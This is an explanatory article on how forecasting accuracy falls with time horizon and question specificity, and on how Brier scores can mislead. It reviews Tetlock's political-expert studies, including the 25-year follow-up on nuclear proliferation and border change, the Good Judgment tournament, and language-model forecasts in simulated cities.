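# How forecasting accuracy falls with time horizon and question specificity

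## What accuracy, horizon and specificity mean, and how scores can mislead

A forecast's accuracy is how closely it matches what happens. Forecasts are usually less accurate the further ahead they extend and the more detailed they are, partly because small errors compound. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of weather simulations, where tiny errors in the starting data grow into chaotic differences within weeks. Researchers can use past forecasts from political experts, tournament entrants, betting markets and statistical models to estimate how much accuracy falls.

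*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) mentions in passing that scores on PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists log predictions, tend to get better the further ahead the forecast reaches. Hobbyists are unlikely to know more about the next five years than about next week. Their questions about distant dates probably differ from their questions about near ones, and a score depends on the question as well as on the forecaster.

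### Horizon, specificity and clarity

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and learning the outcome. A question resolves when it receives its final answer, and it can collect forecasts at many horizons before then. For a question about a November election, a forecast made in June has a horizon of five months, and one made in October has a horizon of one month.

A question is more specific when it covers a smaller share of the possible outcomes. In a wet town, "Will it rain in April?" covers almost every April, while "Will between 3 and 4 millimetres of rain fall on 8 April?" covers very few. Narrower dates, narrower ranges and added conditions make a question more specific.

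Clarity is how unambiguously a question defines what would count as yes. Tetlock and colleagues describe a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words meant. In 1988 and 1997 they asked whether particular countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. India had already set off a nuclear device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power, so "Will India go nuclear?" would have had no agreed answer.

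A question can be vague or clear whether it is broad or narrow. "Will the economy do well?" is vague and broad. "Will there be a sharp downturn in early autumn?" is vague and fairly narrow. "Will the statistics office's first estimate of output for 2030 exceed its figure for 2025?" is clear but broad.

### The Brier score and its parts

Most of the studies that score probabilities use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some studies also add the squared gap for "no", which doubles every figure. The score is "proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

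A good score depends on two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on seven in ten of the days when she gave a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, such as an 80% chance of rain on days that turn out wet and 20% on days that stay dry.

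Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, use a papal election to show that a well-calibrated forecast can be useless. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her calibration looks worse, because one in five of her 10% candidates won rather than one in ten, but her forecast is clearly more useful. It also has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform forecast.

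The base rate is how often events of the kind asked about happen, such as rain on one day in ten. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate *b* can expect a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), and this term sits inside everyone else's score too. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sets out the standard breakdown, which in the terms used here reads:

Brier score = calibration error + *b*(1 − *b*) − discrimination

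MacKay, like many statisticians, calls the last term "resolution". A forecaster can work on calibration and discrimination, but the middle term depends on the questions. It is largest when *b* is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the events become very rare or very common.

A skill score tries to account for how hard the events are to forecast. It is the percentage by which a forecast's Brier score improves on that of a simple rule, such as always stating the base rate. MacKay compares a place where it rains on half of all days with one where it rains on one day in ten. The base-rate rule has a Brier score of 0.25 in the wet place and 0.09 in the dry one. A forecaster who scores 0.20 in the wet place has a skill score of 20%. In the dry place, a score of 0.20 is more than twice as bad as the rule's, so the skill score is negative.

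Other simple rules are useful when a base rate is hard to find. The no-change forecast assumes things will stay as they are, and trend extrapolation assumes the recent rate of change will continue.

### One quantity, several questions

Suppose an index stands at 100 today, and its possible future values follow a bell curve centered on 100, with a standard deviation of 10 after one year and 20 after four. (About two-thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of 100.) Someone who forecasts 100 will miss by an average of 8 points after one year and 16 after four, so the longer forecast is twice as bad when measured in points.

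The same situation can be turned into a yes-or-no question: will the index be within 5 of today's value? The probability is 38% at one year and 20% at four, because the outcomes spread out over time and fewer of them land in that window. A forecaster who knows and states the probability *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so her average score is *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.236 at one year and 0.158 at four. Her score improves by a third because "no" has become a safer answer, even though she knows less about where the index will be.

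Narrowing the window has the same effect. If the horizon stays at one year but the question is whether the index will be within 1 of today's value, the probability falls to 8% and the expected score to 0.073. That is less than a third of the score for the wider window, even though the forecaster's knowledge hasn't changed.

A trend can make a question easier with time in earnest. Let the index drift upwards by 10 a year, with the same spread as before, and ask whether it will be above its starting value. After one year the expected value is 110 and the starting value lies one standard deviation below it. After four years the expected value is 140 and the starting value lies two standard deviations below. The probability of yes rises from 84% to 98%, and the expected Brier score falls from 0.134 to 0.022. The drift grows in proportion to time and the spread only with its square root, so the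 direction becomes surer while the level becomes less sure. (This takes the drift as known. A forecaster who has to estimate it carries an extra error that also grows with the horizon.)

Scores on questions of the form "will it happen by such a date?" can get worse or better as the horizon lengthens, because they depend on cumulative risk, the probability that the event happens at least once before the date. An event with a steady 10% chance each year has a 10% chance of happening within one year, 41% within five and 93% within 25. Over those horizons, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected score worsens from 0.09 to 0.24, then improves to 0.07. Among Tetlock and colleagues' questions about changes to national borders, the share that came true rose from 10% at five years to 23% at 25, and that alone worsened the base-rate rule's score from 0.09 to 0.17.

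Whether a score sums or averages errors can reverse the apparent effect of specificity. Some markets split a quantity into ranges and sell a contract on each. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026), a study of bets on daily high temperatures, sums the squared gaps between forecast and outcome over all the ranges. Under that method, a forecast that gives each of *n* ranges the same probability scores 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.857 with seven ranges and 0.909 with eleven. Averaging the squared gaps instead, as if each range were a separate yes-or-no question, gives 0.122 with seven ranges and 0.083 with eleven. Lower scores are better, so the same uninformed guess looks worse with finer ranges under the first method and better under the second.

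So raw Brier scores from questions of different horizon or width are not comparable, and a score means little without a simple rule's score on the same questions. In the example without drift, the forecaster who knows only the spread gets exactly the same score as the base-rate rule, so her skill is correctly measured as zero at every horizon and width.

Now suppose she learns today where the index will stand in six months. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) grows by 100 a year, so her knowledge removes 50 of the 100 units of variance at one year and 50 of the 400 at four years. Her expected scores then compare with those of the base-rate rule as follows.

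| Question | Horizon | Base rate | Score of the base-rate rule | Her score | Her skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above today's value? | 1 year | 50% | 0.250 | 0.167 | 33% |
| Above today's value? | 4 years | 50% | 0.250 | 0.230 | 8% |
| Within 5 of today's value? | 1 year | 38% | 0.236 | 0.218 | 8% |
| Within 5 of today's value? | 4 years | 20% | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.2% |
| Within 1 of today's value? | 1 year | 8% | 0.073 | 0.072 | 1% |

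Her raw score on the "within 5" question improves from 0.218 to 0.158 as the horizon lengthens, but her skill almost disappears. At one year, her skill falls from 33% on the direction question to 8% with a ten-point window and 1% with a two-point window. We would expect both losses, but neither is visible in the raw scores.

Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, proves a general limit on forecasting gains under the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. The most any forecaster can gain over a baseline that ignores current information equals the amount of information the present contains about the outcome. At horizons where that amount is small, no method can gain much.

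### Clarity is free, specificity is not

In the example, a question-writer could add which office publishes the index, on what day, and what happens if the office later revises the figure. These details would not change the 38%. Clarifying a question does not reduce accuracy, and it protects the score from noise unrelated to the event being forecast. Prieto found that 57 of 2,850 predictions by staff of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, had no end date, so nobody could ever mark them false. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% when an AI search tool determines the answers. They also show that when a constant share of the answers is wrong, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities than by stating the true ones.

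Narrowing the window from 5 to 1 differs from clarifying a question because it removes outcomes that used to count as yes. In practice, one change often does both. Requiring an official declaration made the nuclear question clear, but it also excluded countries with undeclared arsenals, such as Israel. A question-writer who wants clarity without narrowing the question needs a criterion that can be checked and is still about as broad as the thing people care about.

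### Comparing early with late, and long with short

There are two ways to measure how accuracy changes with horizon. A within-question comparison compares early and late forecasts on the same question, such as June and October forecasts of one election. Because the event is the same, its base rate and width cannot explain any difference in accuracy. These comparisons nearly always show accuracy improving as the outcome nears. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports this pattern for both market prices and language models' forecasts.

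Within-question comparisons can also mislead because part of the outcome may already have happened by the time of the later forecasts. A December forecast of the year's rainfall can draw on eleven months of recorded rain. A question about whether something will happen by 31 December gets easier in its last weeks because little time remains. Neither improvement is much evidence of how well anyone could forecast a one-month change when none of it has happened yet.

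A between-question comparison contrasts questions that take a long time to resolve with different questions that resolve soon, such as five-year questions about borders and one-month questions about elections. It is the only way to learn about horizons longer than any single question stays open, but it is vulnerable to all the problems in the worked example: base rates and widths differ, and people choose which questions to ask. Prieto suggests that forecasters may avoid long-range questions that look hopeless and keep the ones that look tractable.

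The mix of questions affects the average Brier score even when every question is reasonable. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and none about the 50% questions averages about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions averages about 0.1, and looks better. If the share of rare events changes with the horizon, the average score changes too.

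The cleanest demonstration comes from simulated worlds, where researchers can find out the true probabilities. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran 15 cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity, paused each at two points, and ran the game forward 1,000 times from each pause. The share of runs in which an event occurs gives its probability *q*. They asked 24 language models for forecasts 3, 5, 7 and 10 game years ahead, and scored each yes-or-no forecast *f* by (*f* − *q*)², the error beyond what someone who knew *q* would incur. This removes the *p*(1 − *p*) term.

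On questions about quantities such as population, traffic and crime, which covered the same five measures at every horizon, the models' average error rose from 0.028 at three years to 0.050 at ten. On yes-or-no questions the error did not rise. On those whose true probability lay between 5% and 95%, the error of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.053 to 0.038, and that of the base-rate rule fell from 0.080 to 0.066. Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of a rise to a change in the mix of questions. An event with a 3% chance over three years may have a 10% chance over ten, and so enter the 5–95% group only at the longer horizon. Even scoring forecasts against the true probabilities does not correct for this change.

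Their results also show how much a model's apparent skill depends on the simple rule it is compared with. On the city quantities, 23 of the 24 models beat the no-change forecast, but only 11 beat a rule that takes the current value and adds the typical change seen in the other cities.

Researchers who compare forecasters on different sets of questions now often adjust for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a method that estimates how hard each question is from many forecasters' scores, subtracts that estimate from the forecasters' scores on it, and adds back the average difficulty. This allows a fair comparison of two forecasters, but it cannot show how accuracy changes with time horizon. The difficulty estimate includes whatever makes long-horizon questions harder, so subtracting it removes that effect from the scores.

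Skill scores are better for that purpose, but they only partly fix the problem. MacKay points out that dividing by the simple rule's score also magnifies differences between forecasters, most of all where the rule's score is smallest. An improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score adds 11 points of skill in the dry place and 4 in the wet place. He concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across sets of events that happen with different frequencies. A skill score that falls with the horizon is still much better evidence than a change in the raw score, provided the rule is sensible and the questions at each horizon are of the same kind.

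## Political experts forecasting one to twenty-five years ahead

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who analyse politics for a living to put probabilities on future events, then waited to see what happened. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. The study covered 284 experts and 82,361 predictions, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with the journalist Dan Gardner. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the typical expert as having a doctorate and 12 years of experience.

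On most questions the expert split ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth being below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, or the governing party losing, keeping or strengthening its majority. Each expert answered about 17 such questions on each of four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. According to a summary of the questions on Open Philanthropy's website, the forecasts looked ahead one or two elections for party control, two or five years for the economy, five or ten years for defence policy, and ten or 25 years for national borders.

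Tetlock's short and long forecasts concerned different outcomes, so comparing their accuracy means comparing different questions. The comparison is better than most of this type because he asked the same kinds of question at both horizons. Each question offered three outcomes that together covered every possibility, which is about as unspecific as a question can be while still leaving something to forecast.

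### The fall over the first five years

The blog Slate Star Codex notes that people often cite Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* as proof that pundits do no better than a chimp throwing darts at a list of possibilities. People also often say that whatever skill pundits have is gone after five years. Tetlock encouraged this second claim by writing in *Superforecasting* that his experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which many readers seem to have taken to mean that it reached chance.

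In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) re-examined the scores in the 2005 book and found that accuracy fell less with time horizon than he had assumed. The book compares "short-term" forecasts of one or two years with "long-term" forecasts, which were mostly three to five years with a few longer. It also compares experts forecasting in their own field with "dilettantes", who were experts forecasting outside theirs. The last column below, added here, shows discrimination minus calibration error. In the standard breakdown of the Brier score, this is the margin by which a forecaster beats someone who always states the base rate.

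| Forecasters | Horizon | Calibration error | Discrimination | Margin over the base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside their field | Short | 0.023 | 0.027 | +0.004 |
| Inside their field | Long | 0.026 | 0.021 | −0.005 |
| Outside their field | Short | 0.024 | 0.023 | −0.001 |
| Outside their field | Long | 0.020 | 0.021 | +0.001 |

Tetlock equates a calibration error of 0.01 with probabilities that missed the true frequencies by about 10 percentage points on average, and a discrimination score of 0.01 with predicting about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Experts in their own field therefore missed by about 15 points at short range and 16 at long range, and predicted about 16% and 13% of the variation, respectively. The dilettantes' results hardly changed between the two ranges.

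Accuracy did decline toward chance, but it was already close to chance at the shortest horizon. The margins in the last column are so small that rounding and averaging could change some of their signs. The book is good evidence that experts found one-year questions about politics very hard. Because they showed so little skill even on those questions, it is weak evidence about how fast skill decays.

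Chance was also harder to beat than it sounds. The "chimp" gives a third of the probability to each of the three outcomes, and the economist Bryan Caplan objected that this helps the chimp a good deal. Tetlock had already divided the possibilities into three plausible ranges, so nobody could bet on growth of a million per cent. A group of Berkeley undergraduates who answered the same sort of questions did far worse than the experts. Collins thinks simple rules that extend the recent past are a fairer comparison. Those rules beat the experts, and more elaborate statistical models beat the experts by more.

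The experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things did not.

At about the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, in one exercise in the book, Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up. He then asked them again with the future split into many detailed scenarios that combined election results, the referendum outcome, the state of the economy and the level of acrimony. Their probabilities should have summed to 1, and did on the plain question, but on the detailed version they summed to 1.58 on average. The sum was 2.09 among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas instead of one big one and were otherwise his better forecasters. Each scenario seemed plausible once it was spelled out. Even after the probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1, the foxes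 were no more accurate than the experts who relied on one big idea.

### The 25-year follow-up

The 2005 book contained little evidence on forecasts beyond five years, because only a few ten-year questions and no 25-year questions had resolved by then. The last of two small sets of longer-range questions resolved in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues scored both sets.

The researchers avoided questions that were too hard, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, and too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. They looked for slow-moving variables that changed in more than 5% but fewer than 25% of cases over 25 years. They chose officially declared nuclear proliferation and border change, including secession. A secession counted only if at least one other state recognized the breakaway territory.

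Thirteen people forecast nuclear proliferation in 1988, and another 34 forecast both proliferation and border changes in 1997. Tetlock counted four of the 1988 group as proliferation specialists because they said they had spent a good portion of their career on nuclear issues. In the 1997 group, he counted 11 as proliferation specialists because they rated themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 and had written on the subject. He counted nine of the 1997 group as border specialists.

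Everyone answered on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. They spent about a minute on each country. Anyone who thought a risk was closer to zero than to 10% had to answer 0, and 65% of all answers were 0.

Each year's list had 21 possible proliferators, making 42 questions. For five of these, the answer was yes within 25 years: India from the 1988 list, and Pakistan and North Korea from both lists. The answer was also yes for nine of the 40 border questions, including those on the break-up of Sudan and on changes between Russia and Georgia, Russia and Ukraine, and Serbia and Kosovo.

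The table compares the average Brier scores of all forecasters with those of two simple rules. The skill scores are calculated from the published figures, with the base-rate rule as the benchmark.

| Subject | Horizon | Share that came true | Forecasters | Base-rate rule | No-change forecast | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | 5 years | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −50% |
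| Proliferation | 10 years | 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Proliferation | 25 years | 12% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 30% |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 36% |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 12% |

The published scores are rounded to two decimal places, which matters most for the smallest scores. For five-year proliferation, one of the 42 questions resolved yes, so the base-rate rule scores 0.023. The forecasters' score, printed as 0.03, could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035, which puts the skill score anywhere between about −8% and −51%. That skill score also depends on a single event, Pakistan's 1998 tests, so it is best ignored. The skill scores in the other rows are more reliable, though each could be off by several percentage points.

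The base-rate rule also relies on hindsight, because it uses how often the events happened in the years being forecast, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997. A positive skill score against it is therefore a real achievement. Anyone could have made the no-change forecast at the time. Measured against that forecast, forecasters' skill at 25 years was about 42% on proliferation and 35% on borders.

Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters' error grew by 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 a year on proliferation. Part of that rise reflects higher base rates at longer horizons, which raised the base-rate rule's score by 0.08 on both subjects between five and 25 years. Over the same span, the forecasters' error rose by 0.04 on proliferation and by slightly more than 0.08 on borders. Between years 10 and 25, the forecasters kept most of their lead over the rule on proliferation but lost most of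 it on borders.

A measure that does not depend on the base rate shows the same pattern. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to critics, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) calculated how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case that came true than to one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. As the horizon lengthened from five to 25 years, the proliferation specialists fell from 98% to 97% and the non-specialists from 93% to 89%. On borders, both groups fell from about 86% to 75%. These figures are very high for political forecasting, but Tetlock and colleagues concede that most of the questions were probably easier than those in other tournaments. The proliferation list, for example, included Sweden and Brazil, which were easy to rank below Pakistan.

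Averaging people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. So individuals lose some of their accuracy at long range because of random error, which averaging can cancel out.

### Where expertise helped

Specialists did better than non-specialists on proliferation but not on borders. Across the three horizons, proliferation specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists. The two groups' calibration was almost the same, so nearly all of the gap came from discrimination, where specialists scored 0.046 and non-specialists 0.023. At 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that came true and 9% to the rest, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%.

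Non-specialists raised more false alarms about nuclear proliferation than specialists did. When non-specialists put its probability above 50%, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for specialists. Tetlock had expected specialists to raise more false alarms, since nuclear danger benefits their careers. The specialists' worst miss was Iran, which they gave a 52% chance of proliferating within 25 years.

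On borders the specialists' average score was 0.097 and the non-specialists' 0.092, a difference well within the noise.

In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast finds it encouraging that both specialists and non-specialists put over 90% of cases on the correct side of 50%. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because always answering "no" would have been right about 92% of the time on proliferation and 85% on borders, compared with 94% and 89% for the non-specialists.

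Several people have tried to explain why knowledge helped forecasters on one subject but not the other. Poast thinks building a nuclear bomb is so technical that a well-informed newspaper reader will misjudge how hard it is, whereas anyone can picture a border war. The political scientist Daniel Treisman proposes that expertise helps only where causes are moderately regular, because amateurs also see very regular patterns and nobody sees very irregular ones. Etel Solingen, who studies proliferation, suspects that the non-specialists reasoned from a general theory in which insecure states seek their own weapons. That would explain why they rated Saudi Arabia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as bigger risks than the specialists did. It also fits President Kennedy's worry in 1963 that 25 or more countries might get the bomb, though only nine had it by 2023.

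These explanations all came after the results, but somebody could at least test Treisman's on new subjects if they judged how regular the causes were before seeing the scores.

### Adding up risk over time

All the questions in the follow-up concerned cumulative risk. If the probability in one period is *f* and stays the same, and the periods are independent, the probability over *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

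If an event has probability *f* in each period, multiplying 1 − *f* across all the periods gives the chance that it never happens. Subtracting that from one gives the chance that it happens at least once. A 1% annual risk of nuclear war therefore comes to 63.4% over a century. People who add the annual risks instead get 100%, and those who average them get 1%.

Tetlock and colleagues used the formula to check whether forecasters' three answers were consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 for the first five years. Ten years is two such periods and 25 years is five, so the consistent answers are 0.2, 0.36 and 0.67. If she instead gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, she is 0.14 too high at ten years and 0.13 too high at 25, an average gap of 0.135. Adding the probabilities would give 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, which differ from her answers by an average of 0.15, so her answers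 are slightly closer to compounding than to adding.

Real forecasters' ten- and 25-year answers were also closer to the compounded figures than to the added ones, differing by 0.08 and 0.10 on average. They raised their probabilities by an average of 0.04 between five and ten years and 0.08 between ten and 25. But most people whose five-year probability was 0.1 or more ended up below the compounded figure, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first answer. Proliferation specialists departed least from the compounded figure and were also the most accurate group.

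The natural interpretation, which Tetlock and colleagues favour, is that people do not raise their estimates enough as the horizon lengthens, though they allow that real risks may speed up or slow down. Caution is also needed because the compounding formula applies only to a forecaster who knows the rate. If a forecaster thinks a border is equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 40% risk every five years, her five-year probability is 20%. Her probability should be 32% at ten years and 46% at 25 years, well below the 67% that comes from compounding 20%. The 25-year figure is lower because a border that stays quiet for the first decade is probably safe.

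If every border had carried the same 10% risk of changing in each five-year period, 19% should have changed within ten years and 41% within 25, but 13% and 23% did. A few fragile borders among many solid ones would produce that pattern. The non-specialists' average forecasts followed it closely, at roughly 7%, 12% and 20% for five, ten and 25 years. A forecaster whose long-range probabilities are lower than a constant risk implies has not necessarily made a mistake.

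Errors can also cancel. A forecaster who starts with a probability that is far too high, 0.5, and raises it only to 0.6 for both longer horizons may be more accurate at 25 years than one who also starts at 0.5 but compounds correctly.

### What sceptics and optimists make of it

Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps. Radical sceptics think long-range political forecasting is futile because tiny differences in starting conditions, which nobody can detect in time, send history down different paths. Collins's *Why prediction is pointless* excerpts a related argument from Tetlock's 2005 book, that history is path-dependent. A technology can gain a decisive lead over better rivals through early luck, so knowing which one is better does not tell you which will win. Moderate meliorists, the optimists, think predictability varies by subject and period, and that some people are better than others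 at finding what is predictable.

The follow-up gives optimists their first systematic evidence of forecasting skill at 25 years, where they previously had only anecdotes. It should shift the views of anyone who thought such skill impossible, but how far is harder to say because the questions were chosen to be forecastable. Skill on hand-picked, slow-moving variables provides little evidence about how common such variables are among the things people want to know.

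Sceptics also object that the specialists may have been lucky, and the optimists have a partial answer. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown slightly if Iran had acquired the bomb and would have survived a nuclear arms race across the Middle East, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it. In 1997 the specialists put the risk of nuclear weapons being used in combat at 5% over ten years, against 13% among non-specialists, and they scored better because no such war came. If one had broken out before 2007, their Brier score on that question would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. The two groups' 50-year forecasts were almost the same, at 29% and 30%, so the specialists' record does not help much in choosing a probability for 2047.

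That problem is central to a separate dispute. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) argues that people can work on improving probability estimates and still worry about systemic collapse. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) replies that expert judgment and forecasting tournaments miss tail risk, the rare disasters that do most of the damage. Both can be right, because specialists in the follow-up separated likely proliferators from unlikely ones, but no catastrophe happened, so the scores provide little evidence of whether they would foresee one. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions because it penalises forecasters far more than the Brier score does for giving a tiny probability to an event that then happens.

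They also acknowledge other weaknesses in the design. Few people expected to find any skill at 25 years, so Tetlock posed these questions sporadically, outside the project's main plan. The samples were small, the test of expertise was crude, the scale was too coarse for rare events and the forecasters had too little time. They add that the questions were easy and the period of history was calm.

Another statistical weakness is that the tests of the specialists' lead on proliferation treat 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate observations, but these are the same 42 questions counted three times, and all the yes answers come from three countries. If India and Pakistan had not tested nuclear weapons in 1998, most of the evidence would look different.

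Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended them to a century, which is further than three points per curve can support. Shortly after the 50-year mark, border forecasts on those curves become as bad as always saying 50%, while proliferation specialists still beat that rule comfortably after 100 years. Always saying 50% is a poor rule for events that seldom happen, and the base-rate rule easily beat it at every horizon.

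To get past the stalemate, Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two camps design the next study together and record their predictions beforehand. A sceptic might predict that specialists will have no advantage beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and an optimist that they will have an advantage of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The proliferation specialists' actual advantage was 0.4, which differs from the sceptic's prediction by four times her margin and from the optimist's by a little over one times his. The same result in a fair study would therefore count heavily against the sceptic. Each side would also nominate questions meant to prove the other wrong, since nobody knows how to draw a random sample of all the questions worth asking.

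Poast would rather ask forecasters conditional questions. He thinks a good theory of politics predicts that one thing will follow if another happens, and that analysts should be judged on such predictions. His example is the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to instability, assuming NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and Western and Central Europe's main powers stayed at peace, so Poast calls the forecast "quite accurate". That seems too generous, because a forecast whose condition is never met has not been tested. Adding a condition makes a question more specific and often more useful for decisions, but many such forecasts will never be scored.

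## The Good Judgment tournament: forecasts months ahead

Tetlock's next large project used questions that would resolve within months, so he could score thousands of people without waiting decades. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university-based teams recruited their own forecasters and sent IARPA a probability for each open question every day. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift et al., 2017) reports that the project was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

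The questions were about world politics and economics, such as whether a particular candidate would win Russia's 2012 presidential election, or whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. A participant told Kokotajlo (2019), who reviews the project in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, that the organisers wanted questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. That rules out most questions on which the status quo was almost certain to hold.

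Good Judgment's forecasters were volunteers with an average age of 40, and most had a degree. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept that status the following year.

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser says most of the forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Friedman, Baker and colleagues found an average horizon of 76 days across 888,328 of them in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). In an early draft of their study, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), the median was 41 days, so half the forecasts came in a question's last six weeks.

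### Accuracy as questions neared their end

The draft also includes Brier scores by horizon. It averages the scores within each question, then takes the mean and median across questions. The lower row leaves out forecasts of 5% or less made in a question's last two weeks, which were mostly very easy.

| Days before the question resolved | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
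|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 or more | 0.189 | 0.158 | 0.127 | 0.052 |
| 29 or fewer | 0.115 | 0.073 | 0.069 | 0.007 |

The mean error fell by 39% for all forecasters and by 46% for superforecasters. Superforecasters forecasting 83 or more days ahead were nearly as accurate as the whole pool was in the last month. The superforecasters' median score in the last month was 0.007, which is equivalent to giving the right answer a 92% probability. Their mean score was ten times higher because they were badly wrong on a few questions.

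This comparison is only partly within-question, because questions open for less than 83 days appear only in the lower row. The draft also has no scores for a simple rule at each horizon, so skill scores can't be calculated from the table.

Forecasters seem to have been suitably less confident at longer range. Moore and colleagues studied 494,552 forecasts from the first three years and found that as news came in, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. Participants were overconfident by about 3% overall, and by 1% if they had both training and a team. Tetlock's earlier experts were much more overconfident. Moore and colleagues think this may be because those experts had no training, practice or prompt feedback.

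### The 300-day comparison

People often repeat that superforecasters do better 300 days ahead than other forecasters do 100 days ahead. Kokotajlo traces the claim to page 94 of *Superforecasting*, which applies it to all four years of the tournament. In a later seminar, Tetlock made a stronger claim, that superforecasters did about as well 400 days ahead as regular people did 80 days ahead. He was describing curves by the psychologist Mark Steyvers, and Kokotajlo found the accompanying graph hard to interpret.

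Muehlhauser describes what is probably the same analysis in a footnote. It is a chart from Good Judgment's unpublished year-four report to IARPA, and it covers yes-or-no questions from years two to four. The chart uses the same kind of discrimination measure as the 25-year follow-up on borders and nuclear weapons. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

About 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters did roughly as well as chance, while superforecasters did much better. Both groups were almost always right just before closing. Superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125, so nearly all of their improvement came in the last four months. Muehlhauser thinks these results are at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" beyond a year.

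The far end of that chart is probably based on few questions. Each tournament season lasted about nine months, so a question forecast 375 days early must have run past the end of a season. Those questions may have been easier or harder than the rest, so the flat stretch between 375 and 125 days could reflect a change in the mix of questions. The measure also doesn't account for calibration, so regular forecasters who scored at chance on it could still have had respectable Brier scores.

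### Why daily scores mix skill with the calendar

A participant's probability stood until she changed it, and her score on a question was the average of her daily scores while it was open. This rewarded both making good initial forecasts and returning to update them.

Suppose an event has a steady daily risk that adds up to 20% over 100 days, and the question closes early if it happens. Two forecasters know this risk and nothing else. One forecasts 20% on the first day and never updates it. The other lowers her probability as time runs out, to 11% with 50 days left and 2% with ten left. If the event doesn't happen, the first forecaster's average squared error is 0.04 and the second's is 0.014, so the second looks almost three times as accurate, although she only adjusted for the time left. If the event happens, she does worse, at 0.72 against 0.64, and over many questions her lead is small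 (0.154 against 0.160). But over a short run of questions that mostly resolve no, her lead would look like skill.

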